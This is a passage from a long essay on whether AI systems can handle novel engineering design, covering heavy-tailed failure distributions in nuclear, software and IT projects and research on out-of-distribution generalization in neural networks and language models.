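The nuclear record also contains some indirect evidence about kinds of failure. Engineers usually estimate a plant's risk by listing the ways it could fail and giving each a probability, so they leave out any failure nobody thought to list. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that such analyses greatly underestimate the losses from nuclear incidents. If unlisted failures explain the underestimate, they point to a heavy tail in kinds of failure. Defenders of the method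 say that many analyses deliberately cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. If so, some of the missing failures were known but out of scope.

### Software faults

Software provides a more direct test, because a researcher can run the same program thousands of times and record which fault causes each failure. *Software reliability* reports an experiment of this kind, using independently generated inputs, in which some faults caused failures far more often than others. Each successive correction divided the remaining failure rate by roughly the same factor.

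In that pattern, the distribution of kinds of fault has a thin tail. Suppose that the most common fault appears often and each further fault is half as likely to appear as the one before. After n runs, the chance that the next run fails because of a fault nobody has seen is about 1.4/n. After 10,000 runs that is about 1 in 7,000, so ordinary testing works well. But this holds only while the inputs come from the same source. Users may do things with a program that the experimenters' inputs never included, and the blog Shape of Code argued in July 2026 that predicting faults reliably is almost impossible because information about how people use programs is so hard to get.

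Other researchers count the faults in each part of a program, and they disagree about how those counts are distributed. *An Analysis of Bug Distribution in Object Oriented Systems* (2009) found power laws in two large programming tools, Eclipse and Netbeans, for both the number of faults per unit of code and the number of units each fault affects. *The Distribution of Program Sizes and Its Implications* (2009) instead fitted Eclipse's faults with a Weibull distribution, whose tail can be thin or heavy depending on one parameter. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) studied two public collections of faults, in which about 16 percent of modules contained all the known faults and most of the faulty modules had just one. It describes the distribution as a "long-tailed exponential", though an exponential tail is thin by the usual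 definition.

Whichever curve is right, these studies measure where faults are and how far they spread. A file with forty faults might contain forty different mistakes or one mistake repeated forty times. The counts are closer to measuring a tail in consequences, and they are little help in estimating how many kinds of fault a programmer has to be ready for.

### Losses and design problems

A heavy tail in costs or losses doesn't show that design problems are heavy-tailed. An IT project can overrun because the client keeps changing the goal, because the staff resist the new system, or because somebody set the budget in a hurry. The workflow that cost $425,000 probably required no unprecedented engineering. The cost of an accident also depends on where it happens. Wheatley and colleagues point out that New York and Zurich both have nuclear plants fairly close by, and that making either city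 uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars. The same fault at a remote plant would cost far less and be no easier to foresee.

Ordinary problems can also have enormous consequences. To explain the overruns in IT, Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated a project with 300 components. About half were connected to no others, while one was connected to 75 and another to 25. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component went over budget by a random amount, and the overrun spread to the components connected to it. Project costs roughly followed a power law, although every run began with the same kind of problem. The fit was marginal, and the researchers had built in the two highly connected components, so the simulation can't establish that real overruns arise this way. But it does show that consequences can have a heavy tail even when the kinds of problem that cause them do not.

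Managers also tend to overestimate how new their projects are. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 1,300 IT projects and found no correlation between how unique a project was and how unique its managers believed it to be. Projects that seemed unique to their managers performed worse. Many managers of failed projects would have found precedents if they had looked, and an AI system trained on records of those precedents might have found them too.

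### Normal and radical design

How much novelty engineers face depends on the kind of design they do. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti distinguished normal design from radical design. In normal design, engineers improve a device whose working principle and usual arrangement they already know. In radical design, they largely lack this knowledge and can't assume the device will work at all. Vincenti thought normal design makes up by far the larger part of everyday engineering.

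His distinction fits the history of aircraft engines well. In the 1930s, designers of new piston engines could be confident that pistons turning a crankshaft would drive a propeller, and they worked on getting more power from less weight. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany were trying to build a turbojet, in which a compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in it continuously, and the hot gas drives a turbine before leaving as a jet. Compressors and turbines already existed, but nobody knew how to burn so much fuel so steadily in such a small space. When Whittle first ran his engine in 1937, it kept accelerating after he closed the fuel valve, because fuel had collected inside. Even a complete record of piston engine failures would not have prepared him for this problem.

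Turbojet work later became normal design. Between the 1950s and the late 1990s, the thrust of a typical airliner engine grew more than twentyfold, while in-flight shutdowns fell from about 40 per 100,000 flight hours to fewer than 1. Engineers kept meeting problems that were new in detail, but a long record of similar engines helped with most of them.

The textbook *Aircraft Engine Design* contrasts the known solutions in design handbooks with the "altogether new problems" that make up the most challenging and productive part of an engineering career. The book teaches design with the gas turbine, whose working principle is decades old, so many of its new problems are new combinations of requirements for a familiar machine. The passage therefore supports premise 1 for ordinary engineering less than it might seem to.

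Premise 1 is strongest for radical design, which is almost certain to raise unfamiliar problems. The rocket valve is mostly normal design, apart from the few questions the new propellant raises.

### How engineers shrink tails

Engineers also work to make rare cases less frequent or less harmful. The simplest way is to add a safety margin by building something stronger than it should need to be. How well this works depends on how heavy the tail of the load distribution is.

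Suppose pressure surges in the valve follow a normal distribution with an average of 100 bar and a standard deviation of 10 bar. If the valve body can withstand 130 bar, three standard deviations above the average, about 1 surge in 740 will exceed its limit. If the engineers make the body only 23 percent stronger, so that it can withstand 160 bar, or six standard deviations above the average, the chance falls to about 1 in a billion.

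Suppose instead that a surge above 130 bar is just as likely as before, but the tail beyond it follows a power law with α = 2. The chance of exceeding 160 bar is then about 1 in 1,100. Doubling the limit from 130 to 260 bar cuts the chance of exceeding it only fourfold, to about 1 in 3,000. To reach 1 in a billion, the body would have to withstand about 150,000 bar, which is hopeless. Some natural loads have even heavier tails. *Regression to the Tail* lists an α of 1.1 for the volume of water in floods, so doubling the volume a structure can handle would only slightly more than halve the chance of exceeding it.

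The engineer may not know which tail applies, because a few thousand recorded surges are almost no help in estimating the size of a one-in-a-billion surge. So engineers often limit the load as well as strengthen the part. A relief valve that opens at 140 bar keeps the pressure near that level, however the surges would otherwise be distributed, as long as it opens and can release liquid fast enough.

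Redundancy protects against a relief valve failing to open. If one valve sticks once in 1,000 surges, two independent valves will both stick about once in a million. But if ice blocks both valves together once in 10,000 surges, the pair will fail slightly more often than once in 10,000, and adding a third valve of the same type in the same place will hardly help. At Fukushima, a tsunami about 14 metres high disabled nearly all the backup generators together. The plant's designers had planned for a tsunami less than half that height.

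Stated operating limits mean that a design has to handle fewer kinds of cases. A manufacturer may approve the rocket valve for only one propellant, a range of temperatures and a maximum number of openings. Any use outside those limits needs a new analysis. This works when people can control the conditions of use, which they can't do for hazards such as the height of a tsunami.

Standard parts also reduce the number of kinds. A common bolt has been used in many machines for a long time, so its rare failures have had time to appear, while a part made for one machine has almost no record. In an interview for Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, Flyvbjerg said that people are bad at getting things right the first time and learn by trial and error. In his database, solar projects, which repeat the same panel many times, avoid overruns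 best. Transmission lines and wind farms come next, while nuclear plants and hydroelectric dams are prone to huge overruns. Boston University researchers, using separate data on 662 energy projects, also found that wind and solar carry less construction risk. Solar farms are simpler than nuclear plants in other ways too, so standard parts probably don't explain the whole difference.

Finally, engineers test in stages. They might pressurize the valve body alone, then cycle the whole valve with a harmless liquid, then use the propellant at low pressure, and then fire an engine. Each stage adds a few new conditions, so a failure does less damage and its cause is easier to find. But tests are weak evidence that a failure is extremely rare. A thousand trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330. Any claim of a 1-in-a-billion failure rate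 has to come from a model of the load and the materials, and if the model is wrong about the tail, the tests will probably not reveal the error.

### Which branches meet premise 1

Premise 1 is weakest where engineers understand the loads, use standard parts and can control how people use the product. Ordinary buildings, pressure vessels, power lines, solar farms and established types of jet engine largely fit this description. Their designers have removed much of the tail in kinds, and an AI system that followed the same codes and used the same parts would benefit too.

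Nuclear power has a heavy tail in consequences, even though much of the work on an established reactor type is normal design. The chance of an accident per reactor has fallen since the 1970s, but one extreme accident can still outweigh all the others. For AI, this mainly affects how reliable a design has to be. Custom IT systems also have a heavy tail in costs. Their tail in kinds may be thin when the inputs stay the same, but could become much heavier when the software has to handle unexpected user behavior and work with other systems that keep changing.

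Premise 1 holds most clearly for the first working example of a new type of engine, reactor or machine, and for the unfamiliar parts of an otherwise normal design, such as the seal in the rocket valve. These cases are a small part of engineering if Vincenti is right about how common normal design is. But the argument's conclusion is about novel engineering, so the premise doesn't have to hold for the rest.

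## What "out of distribution" means and when extrapolation is possible

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how the new case differs from the training data. People use "out of distribution" for at least four kinds of change, and a learner is much more likely to handle some than others.

### Four kinds of change

A kind of case that appears in the training data can become more or less common when the model is used. Suppose a model diagnoses pump failures and was trained on records in which ice caused 1 failure in 100. It correctly diagnoses 70 percent of the ice failures and 99 percent of the others, so its overall error rate is 1.3 percent. If the manufacturer then sells pumps in the Arctic, where ice causes half the failures, the error rate rises to 15.5 percent, even though no new kind of failure has appeared. The usual remedy is to collect more ice failures or give the existing ones more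 weight in training, which works only if the records contain some.

An input can be out of distribution because its value lies outside the range of the training data. When liquid moves slowly through a pipe, doubling the flow doubles the pressure lost along the way. At higher speeds the flow becomes turbulent, and doubling it multiplies the loss by between three and four. A model trained only on slow flow may extend the slow-flow rule far beyond the speeds where it holds.

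Familiar parts can appear in a new combination. A valve might use a spring, a seal and an actuator that each have a long record of use, though nobody has combined them in one valve.

Finally, the mechanism can change, so that the same description leads to a different result. Suppose a supplier changes an additive in its rubber but keeps the part number. The records show that this part survives in kerosene, but the new version doesn't.

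*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) uses the standard terms covariate shift, for a change in which inputs occur, and posterior drift, for a change in the rule that connects inputs to answers. The Arctic pumps, the faster flow and the new valve are all covariate shift, while the new additive is posterior drift because the records don't list it. If they did, the new rubber would be an input with an unfamiliar value, which is covariate shift.

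A change in frequency is too weak to support the argument about AI, because more data can fix it. A changed mechanism supports premise 2 well, but it limits engineers too, since an engineer with the same records would also expect the rubber to survive. Premise 2 must hold for values beyond the trained range and for new combinations to show a limit specific to AI. Engineers often handle both using formulas and their knowledge of how each part behaves, and much of the novelty in designs is of these two kinds.

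### Do models only interpolate?

A common version of premise 2 is that neural networks only interpolate, meaning they fill the gaps between their training examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) tested this claim using a geometric definition, in which a new case counts as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training data and as extrapolation if it falls outside. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

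With enough dimensions, nearly every new case falls outside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose a company has data on 1,000 valves, each described by 100 independent measurements. The next valve has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new high or low in any one measurement, so it has about an 18 percent chance of doing so in at least one, which would put it outside the hull. Many new valves that set no high or low are also outside, because they are extreme in a combination of measurements, such as being unusually heavy for their width.

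A 1988 theorem shows that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, interpolation becomes likely at around 2^(d/2)/d examples when d is large. This formula gives about 50 examples for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100. Balestriero and his co-authors found the same pattern in real images from ImageNet, a standard collection. They used a network's internal description of each image, a list of 512 numbers. With only 10 of these numbers, 90 percent of the test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 it was 26 percent, and with 30 it was 1 percent.

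Networks classify such images well, so the claim that they only interpolate is false in this sense. But this is weak evidence that they can handle anything unfamiliar, because the test images came from the same source as the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require this sort of extrapolation even when the distribution doesn't change, because most of a high-dimensional shape's volume is near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5 percent of the radius contains more than 99 percent of the volume. Even ordinary examples, such as a photograph of a cat or a routine kerosene valve, therefore count as extrapolation by this standard.

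In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the hull had been measured in the wrong space. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and everyday images, and found that he could compress the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer to eight, and sometimes four, with almost no change in accuracy. Better networks needed fewer dimensions. In this compressed space, most test images were inside the hull.

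A valve handle shows how both results can be right. Suppose somebody has tested the valve with the handle at every multiple of 30 degrees and recorded the position of the handle's tip as horizontal and vertical coordinates. The twelve tested positions are the corners of a polygon. At 45 degrees the tip is slightly outside the polygon, so this case counts as extrapolation. If the position is recorded as an angle instead, 45 is between 30 and 60, so the same case is interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They showed that data on a single curve can be nearly impossible to interpolate if the curve bends through many dimensions, and warned that common methods of compressing data hide this. Neither side's measurement shows which description matters for the network's answers.

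The hull can also mislead when a case is inside it but far from every training example. If engineers have tested a rubber seal at 20 °C and at −180 °C, then −60 °C is inside the hull, but they have no examples near it, and rubber can turn from flexible to glassy between the two tested temperatures. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to the training examples predicted accuracy better than membership of the hull did, especially in his better networks. This gives some support to premise 2, but he tested only small image classifiers, and "close" again depends on how the network represents the cases.

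### No free lunch

Every learning method has an average accuracy of 50 percent on unseen cases if the average counts all possible problems with two possible answers equally. David Wolpert published this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. It is the best known of several theorems that look like proofs that learning must fail outside the training data.

Suppose a valve can have one of two seals, one of two springs and one of two coatings, which makes eight designs. An engineer has tested six of them. Each of the other two may work or fail, which makes four possible outcomes. If all four are equally likely whatever the six tests showed, any prediction about whether an untested design works will be right half the time on average.

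The whole result comes from the assumption of equal likelihood. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under this assumption, the training data provide no evidence about the test cases. But an engineer who tested six valves and found that every design with the first seal leaked and every design with the second held would expect the pattern to continue.

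Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) made the objection precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that produces them, so data with a pattern have low complexity. Almost all possible data lack a pattern. Of all strings with a given number of binary digits, at most about 1 in 500,000 can be produced by a program even 20 digits shorter than the string. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless ones, where no method can learn.

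Real data have patterns that networks can learn. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the correct answers in a range of real datasets, which would have been practically impossible if the answers had been random. Networks designed for images even learned useful patterns from tables of data such as flight delays, after the researchers rearranged each row into a picture. Language models gave higher probability to simple number sequences even before training, and GPT-3, a trained model, did so strongly. These results suggest that networks favor simple patterns and that real problems tend to have them, a match that learning requires.

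Much of engineering also has short descriptions, such as the formula for the stress in a cylinder. The no-free-lunch theorem's assumption is closer to the truth for arbitrary facts, such as a supplier's choice of additive. But the theorem can't be the basis of premise 2, because it applies to every unseen case, including ordinary ones. If its assumption held in the real world, both AI and human engineers would fail on routine valves.

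### A bound from above

Other theorems compare performance on old and new cases directly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a learner that trains in one setting and then works in another, such as a spam filter that moves to a new user's email. Apart from a correction for limited samples, their main result is

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½d + λ.

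The learner chooses a model from some class. The number d, which runs from 0 to 2, measures how much the old and new inputs differ in ways that affect how often models in that class disagree. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between a pair's rate of disagreement on new cases and its rate on old ones. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on old cases and error on new cases that any single model in the class achieves.

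The formula only limits the error from above, so a learner can succeed even when the value on the right is large. Suppose a type of valve leaks at any pressure above 50 bar, and every model in the class has the form "leaks above t bar". The training tests run from 0 to 100 bar, and a new valve has to work between 200 and 300 bar. The learner sets t at about 50 and correctly predicts that the new valve will leak at every pressure in that range. But a model with t = 150 and one with t = 350 agree on all the old cases and disagree on all the new ones, so d is 2. The bound therefore allows an error of 100 percent, although the actual error is zero.

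The term λ does give a limit from below. No model in the class has a total error under λ, so

error on new cases ≥ λ − error on old cases.

If λ is 40 percent and the learner gets 2 percent of old cases wrong, it will get at least 38 percent of the new ones wrong. Ben-David and colleagues note that when λ is large, there is no hope of finding a good model for the new setting by training only on the old one. But λ depends on the class of models being considered. A large neural network can represent one rule for kerosene and another for the new propellant, so λ may be close to zero even if the network never learns the second rule. λ stays large for every class only when identical inputs need different answers in the two settings, as with the rubber whose additive changed.

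### What a proof of failure needs

A companion paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), proves a lower bound on error. In a simple version, all the old cases are at odd marks on a ruler, and their correct answer is 0. The new cases are all at even marks, where the correct answer is always 0 in one possible world and always 1 in another. The learner sees the old cases with their answers and the new cases without them, so its data are the same in both worlds. Whatever it predicts, its error rates on the new cases in the two worlds add up to 100 percent, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time.

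The learner fails however many examples it has, even though the old and new cases can be almost indistinguishable as groups and the rule at the odd marks never changes. By the same reasoning, if the two worlds differ on only a share q of the new cases, the learner's error is at least q/2 in one of those worlds.

So a proof that AI must fail at novel engineering has to assume that everything available to the system fits at least two possibilities equally well, and that these give opposite answers about the new design. This is implausible for the stress in a valve body, because physics would have to be very strange for the formula to hold at every tested diameter and fail at the next one. It is much more plausible for the seal. Known chemistry may not settle whether the propellant attacks the rubber, and in that case rereading old reports won't help.

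The theorem applies only to learners that have no answers for any new case. Soaking one seal in the propellant provides one, and may rule out one of the two worlds. Because the theorem covers every possible learner, including a human engineer with the same information, it is a good reason to run experiments but a poor reason to think AI has a special weakness. Ben-David, Luu and their co-authors wrote that adapting to new settings clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines, and that the challenge is to find the assumptions that explain why.

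The problem can remain unmanageable even under stronger assumptions about how the old and new settings are related. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows. But in some of the settings they studied, most of the examples could be cases from the new setting without answers, which are usually much easier to get.

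The impossibility paper also shows why the kind of change matters. One popular method gives extra weight to old examples that resemble the new cases. In one of the paper's examples, this reduces the error on new cases from 100 percent to zero, but in another it raises the error from zero to 100 percent. The learner's data look the same in both, but in the second example the rule itself has changed for the new cases, so the old examples that resemble them most are the most misleading.

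### Straight lines beyond the data

These theorems don't establish what an actual network does beyond its data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, using networks built from ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made up of straight pieces. They found that as inputs move outside the training range in any direction from the origin, the output soon follows a straight line. They proved this for infinitely wide networks with two layers. In experiments with finite networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the output beyond the data.

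Suppose such a network learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1, and continues past x = 1 along the tangent at that point, y = 2x − 1. At x = 3 it predicts 5 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it predicts 19 instead of 100. More examples between −1 and 1 would make the curve more accurate there, but wouldn't bend the line outside that range. This is close to Howard's picture of a fitted curve, except that the network continues in a straight line instead of veering off.

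A different representation removes the problem. For positive x, taking logarithms turns y = x² into log y = 2 log x, which is a straight line in log x. A line fitted to the logarithms for x between 0.5 and 1 has a slope of exactly 2, and predicts y = 9 at x = 3 and y = 100 at x = 10. The data still cover only a narrow range, but the learner now assumes a power law, which happens to be correct here.

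Xu and colleagues think that in many cases networks extrapolate well because somebody has built the curved part of the problem into the network or its inputs, so the network only has to learn a straight-line relation. They tested the idea on the motion of several bodies under gravity. A network that received each body's mass, position and velocity did poorly on masses and distances outside its training range. They then supplied, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one multiplied by the displacement between them and divided by the cube of the distance. These inputs contain no new information, since the network could in principle have calculated them, but now it only had to add them up and scale the result, and it extrapolated much better.

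Another test was to find the shortest route through a network of roads. The standard method repeatedly adds the length of a road to the best distance found so far, then keeps the smallest result. Neural networks with a built-in step for taking the minimum only had to learn the addition, and they worked on maps with sizes and road lengths not seen in training. Networks that added up their inputs instead of taking the minimum did badly on those maps.

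The networks extrapolated straight-line relations reliably when the training examples varied in every direction, but made much larger errors when one input had stayed constant. If engineers tested every valve at 20 °C, a network trained on the results could not learn the effect of temperature, however simple that effect is.

For premise 2, it matters who finds the right representation. In the gravity experiment, the researchers found it, and they already knew the law of gravity. Xu and colleagues say that this step often requires expert knowledge or an extensive search over models, but that networks may also learn useful representations from large amounts of other data. An LLM's training data includes the law of gravity. If the LLM recognizes that the law applies, it can write out the formula and calculate with it at any distance, without extending a fitted curve. It is then most likely to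 go wrong in choosing the formula. Howard complains that LLMs design something superficially similar to what he asked for, which would be a failure of this sort.

Training a network to represent old and new cases similarly doesn't guarantee that it will work on the new ones either. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the two sets of cases match perfectly in the learned representation, and the network does well on the old cases but fails on the new ones. It fails because the features that marked each class in the old cases mark a different class in the new ones.

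### How engineers bring new cases into range

Engineers have changed representations for this purpose since long before neural networks. Their main tool is the dimensionless group, a combination of quantities whose units cancel. The best-known one is the Reynolds number,

Re = ρvL/μ,

where ρ is the density of the fluid, v its speed, L the size of the object and μ the fluid's viscosity, or resistance to flowing. It compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. If two objects have the same shape and orientation, and fluid flows past them at the same Reynolds number, the pattern of flow is the same at both scales, provided nothing else matters, such as the speed of sound.

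An aircraft whose wing measures 4 metres from front to back, landing at 70 metres per second, has a Reynolds number of about 19 million. A one-tenth scale model in ordinary air at the same speed has a Reynolds number of only 1.9 million, so the real aircraft is well outside the range of such tests. If engineers raise the air pressure in the wind tunnel tenfold, the density also rises tenfold while the viscosity hardly changes, and the model reaches 19 million. The aircraft is still ten times larger than anything in the tunnel, but its Reynolds number now matches the model's, so the engineers can calculate its lift and drag from measurements on the model.

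This also reduces how much data they need. The drag on a given shape at low speed depends on its size, its speed, and the density and viscosity of the fluid. Testing ten values of each in every combination would take 10,000 runs. Dividing drag by density, speed squared and size squared removes its units. The result depends only on the Reynolds number, so ten runs may be enough to draw the curve. In the terms used for the missing mass, this reduces the number of kinds of case from 10,000 to ten.

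The method works only if the engineers have included every quantity that matters. Near the speed of sound, air compresses and shock waves form, so the model must also match the aircraft's Mach number, which is its speed divided by the speed of sound. A table based on the Reynolds number alone would be badly wrong there, and engineers couldn't tell that from the low-speed data. The curve can also change shape outside the tested range. Flow in a pipe usually becomes turbulent at a Reynolds number of around 2,300, so someone with data only from below that point could mistakenly apply the rule for laminar (smooth) flow above it.

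However, that threshold is about the same for water, kerosene and most other simple liquids. Engineers can therefore use water tests to predict when the flow in the new rocket valve will turn turbulent, as long as they know the propellant's density and viscosity. They can't use any dimensionless group for the flow to predict whether the propellant will dissolve the seal.

### When familiar parts are enough

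Recombination means handling a new case by putting familiar parts together in an unfamiliar way. It can let a learner handle far more cases than it could ever see. If a design has T positions and each can hold any of D parts, there are D^T possible designs, so six positions with ten possible parts each allow a million designs.

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, worked out when a few of these are enough for learning the rest. In their setting a task is a sequence of T steps, and each step follows one of D rules. They proved that a suitable learner needs only about

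D ln(100DT)

randomly chosen training tasks. It then identifies the rules in a new task correctly with a probability of at least 98 percent. For ten options and six positions, this comes to 87 tasks out of a million.

The reason is that the learner only has to see every option in every position, not every combination. A random design has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a given option in a given position, so the chance that 87 random designs all lack it is 0.9^87, or about 1 in 10,000. There are 60 such pairings of option and position, so the chance of missing at least one is below 1 percent. Adding a seventh position multiplies the number of designs by ten but adds only two training tasks.

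The theorem assumes that the training tasks are drawn uniformly at random and that any number of examples of each is available. It also assumes that the learner sees a few worked examples of the new task, and that the rules differ enough for the learner to tell them apart from those examples. Most importantly, the rule for each step must stay the same whatever the other steps are, though a step can use the results of earlier ones, as a valve's spring responds to the pressure that reaches it.

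Actual networks came close to this in a simple test. A model received strings of 15 binary digits and had to determine whether the number of 1s in seven secret positions was odd, working out the positions from examples. There are 6,435 ways to choose the positions, and after training on about 122 of them, the model was more than 95 percent accurate on the others. It did this only by writing out a running result after each secret position. In a smaller version of the test, models that had to answer in one step did little better than guessing, however many tasks they trained on. Without the intermediate steps, each set of positions is a separate kind of task, with no shared parts to learn.

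In an experiment on translating a word through a series of languages, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, much faster than the formula implies. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that errors build up with each step. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete ten steps correctly about 90 percent of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37 percent of the time.

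Which tasks are missing from training matters more than how many are included. In a version with ten digits and three secret positions, the researchers removed every task that used both position 4 and position 6. The model had seen each position separately, and it was 96.2 percent accurate on tasks that combined them. In another run, they removed every task in which position 5 came second in the sequence. The model had seen position 5 elsewhere in the sequence, but its accuracy on the removed tasks was 45.6 percent, no better than guessing. An engineering equivalent might be a plastic that has long been used as an electrical insulator but never as a seal.

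Engineers repeat what has worked and avoid what they expect to fail, so design records are not a random sample of all combinations, and some options never appear in some positions. Parts also affect each other in ways that their separate records do not reveal. Titanium and liquid oxygen are both common in rockets, but titanium can ignite in liquid oxygen after a sharp knock. Someone who knows the chemistry can foresee this, but a learner that treats the metal and the liquid as independent cannot.

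If the learner knows no rule for these interactions, it has to learn each pair separately. Ten seal materials and ten propellants then involve 100 facts instead of 20, and interactions among larger groups of parts multiply the number again, as in Wentworth's example of the self-driving car. Recombination can therefore cover much of the rocket valve, including its body, spring and actuator. But the new propellant isn't a familiar part, and until somebody tests it or works out its chemistry, the training data contain no pair that includes it.

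## Experiments that keep part of the world out of training

Premise 2, that learned systems are unreliable outside their training distribution, is hard to test on a commercial LLM because outsiders rarely know what is in its training data. If the model solves a strange problem, it may have trained on a published solution, and if it fails, the problem may simply be hard. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by training a model on data that leaves out one part of the world, then testing it on that part.

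### Puzzles with letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this with letter puzzles. They wanted to know whether a chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer, still helps with cases unlike those in training. They trained small language models from scratch, so the models had seen only the puzzles.

Each puzzle has a string of letters and two operations to apply in order. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. For the string APPL with F1 followed by F2, the correct intermediate result is NCCY and the correct answer is CCYN.

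Two operations applied in two steps make four possible sequences. The models were always right on sequences included in training. When the researchers trained them on three of the sequences and tested them on the fourth, F2 followed by F2, only 0.01 percent of the responses were fully correct. The models showed the right working every time but almost always gave the wrong final answer.

Another test suggests that the models were repeating the sequence they had learned. The researchers trained them only on F1 followed by F2, then asked for F2 followed by F1. The models always gave the right answer, but their working was never correct. These two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that repeated the familiar sequence would do the same. When the researchers instead paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, for which the order does matter, accuracy on the swapped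 order was zero.

Models trained on four-letter strings solved none with two, three, five or six letters. In one example, a model received five letters and returned four. The models also failed on letters missing from their training, but this result is less convincing. A model starts with no alphabet, so the letters are arbitrary symbols to it, and if the training data never include F1 applied to Q, it has little basis for working out the result. The models also failed to apply F2 to unseen letters, which is a fairer test because moving the first symbol to the end works the same way for any symbols.

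Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical account of these failures, which is much weaker than the experiments. For errors measured from 0 to 1, their main theorem is

error on new cases ≤ error in training + 2Δ + a correction for limited samples.

Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of cases under the old and new distributions. Like the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. If the new cases never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is 200 percent, so it rules out nothing.

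A second theorem is that the chance of success falls exponentially once a task is new enough. The proof assumes that each new element in a task multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1, independently of the others, so the exponential decline only restates the assumption. If each new element halves the chance, for example, three reduce it to an eighth of its original value. The theorem also places the decline beyond a positive threshold, but the threshold in the proof is never positive. It equals ln π₀/κ, where π₀ is the success rate on familiar tasks and κ is a positive constant, and π₀ is at most 1. The paper presents its formula for the effect of length as a modeling assumption.

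### Whether the result carries over to large models

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objected that the puzzles require computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or notice a mistake and try something else. He considered the main model, with only about 600,000 parameters, far too small to reason. He also criticized the paper for never comparing the models with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own fields.

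The objection about size is the easiest to check, because the paper includes models of up to 3 billion parameters. These were trained from scratch and failed in the same way. The researchers also took two LLMs already trained on ordinary text and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on the puzzles. A LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 14 billion both solved every puzzle of a familiar kind. On puzzles that combined familiar operations in a new way, LLaMA was right 8.5 percent of the time and Qwen 0.01 percent. After training on two-step puzzles, neither could solve one-step puzzles.

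But fine-tuning is a poor test of what these LLMs could do with their existing knowledge. The researchers ran 24,000 rounds of it with 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in one rigid format. F1 and F2 appeared as bare symbols with no explanation, whereas someone using an LLM would normally describe the operations in words. The experiment is good evidence that narrow training produces narrow skills, even in a large model, which could matter to a company that fine-tunes an LLM on its own valve designs. It is weaker evidence about how an LLM would handle a new problem that is clearly described.

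The number of combinations in training probably matters too. The networks that Abedsoltan and colleagues trained on about 122 combinations could handle new ones. The models trained on the letter puzzles failed, even though their three training combinations included each operation in each position, as the theory of recombination requires. This is probably because a network can easily memorize three separate routines, but with 122 it does better to learn the parts they share. An LLM's training text contains far more than three combinations of most common operations.

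The failures were also easy to repair. When the researchers fine-tuned a model with a few examples of the missing combination, at a data ratio of 0.015 percent, it quickly learned to solve the rest. Zhao and colleagues consider this a patch that extends the training distribution slightly and leaves the underlying weakness in place. The quick repair could also mean that the model already had nearly everything it needed. In engineering, the repair is useful only if someone can supply those few examples. Someone can write them for a letter puzzle, but getting them for the new propellant requires running tests.

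More recent results make it hard to maintain the strongest reading of the paper, that written-out reasoning works only near the training data. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). For that reading to hold, the solution to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve would have to count as near the training data.

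### Longer inputs

Training only on four-letter strings doesn't show a model that length can vary. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) describes a fairer test, which trained small transformers, the type of network used in LLMs, on inputs of 8 to 32 items and tested them on inputs of up to 256. For each task, the researchers tried three network sizes and nine ways of representing each item's position, with five training runs per combination. They counted a task as solved if at least one trained network scored above 90 percent at every length, on a scale where guessing usually scores zero.

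By this generous standard, the networks solved 6 of 16 tasks. For example, they could determine whether a string contained more 1s than 0s, even for strings eight times longer than any in training. They could not add binary numbers or determine whether a route connects two points in a network.

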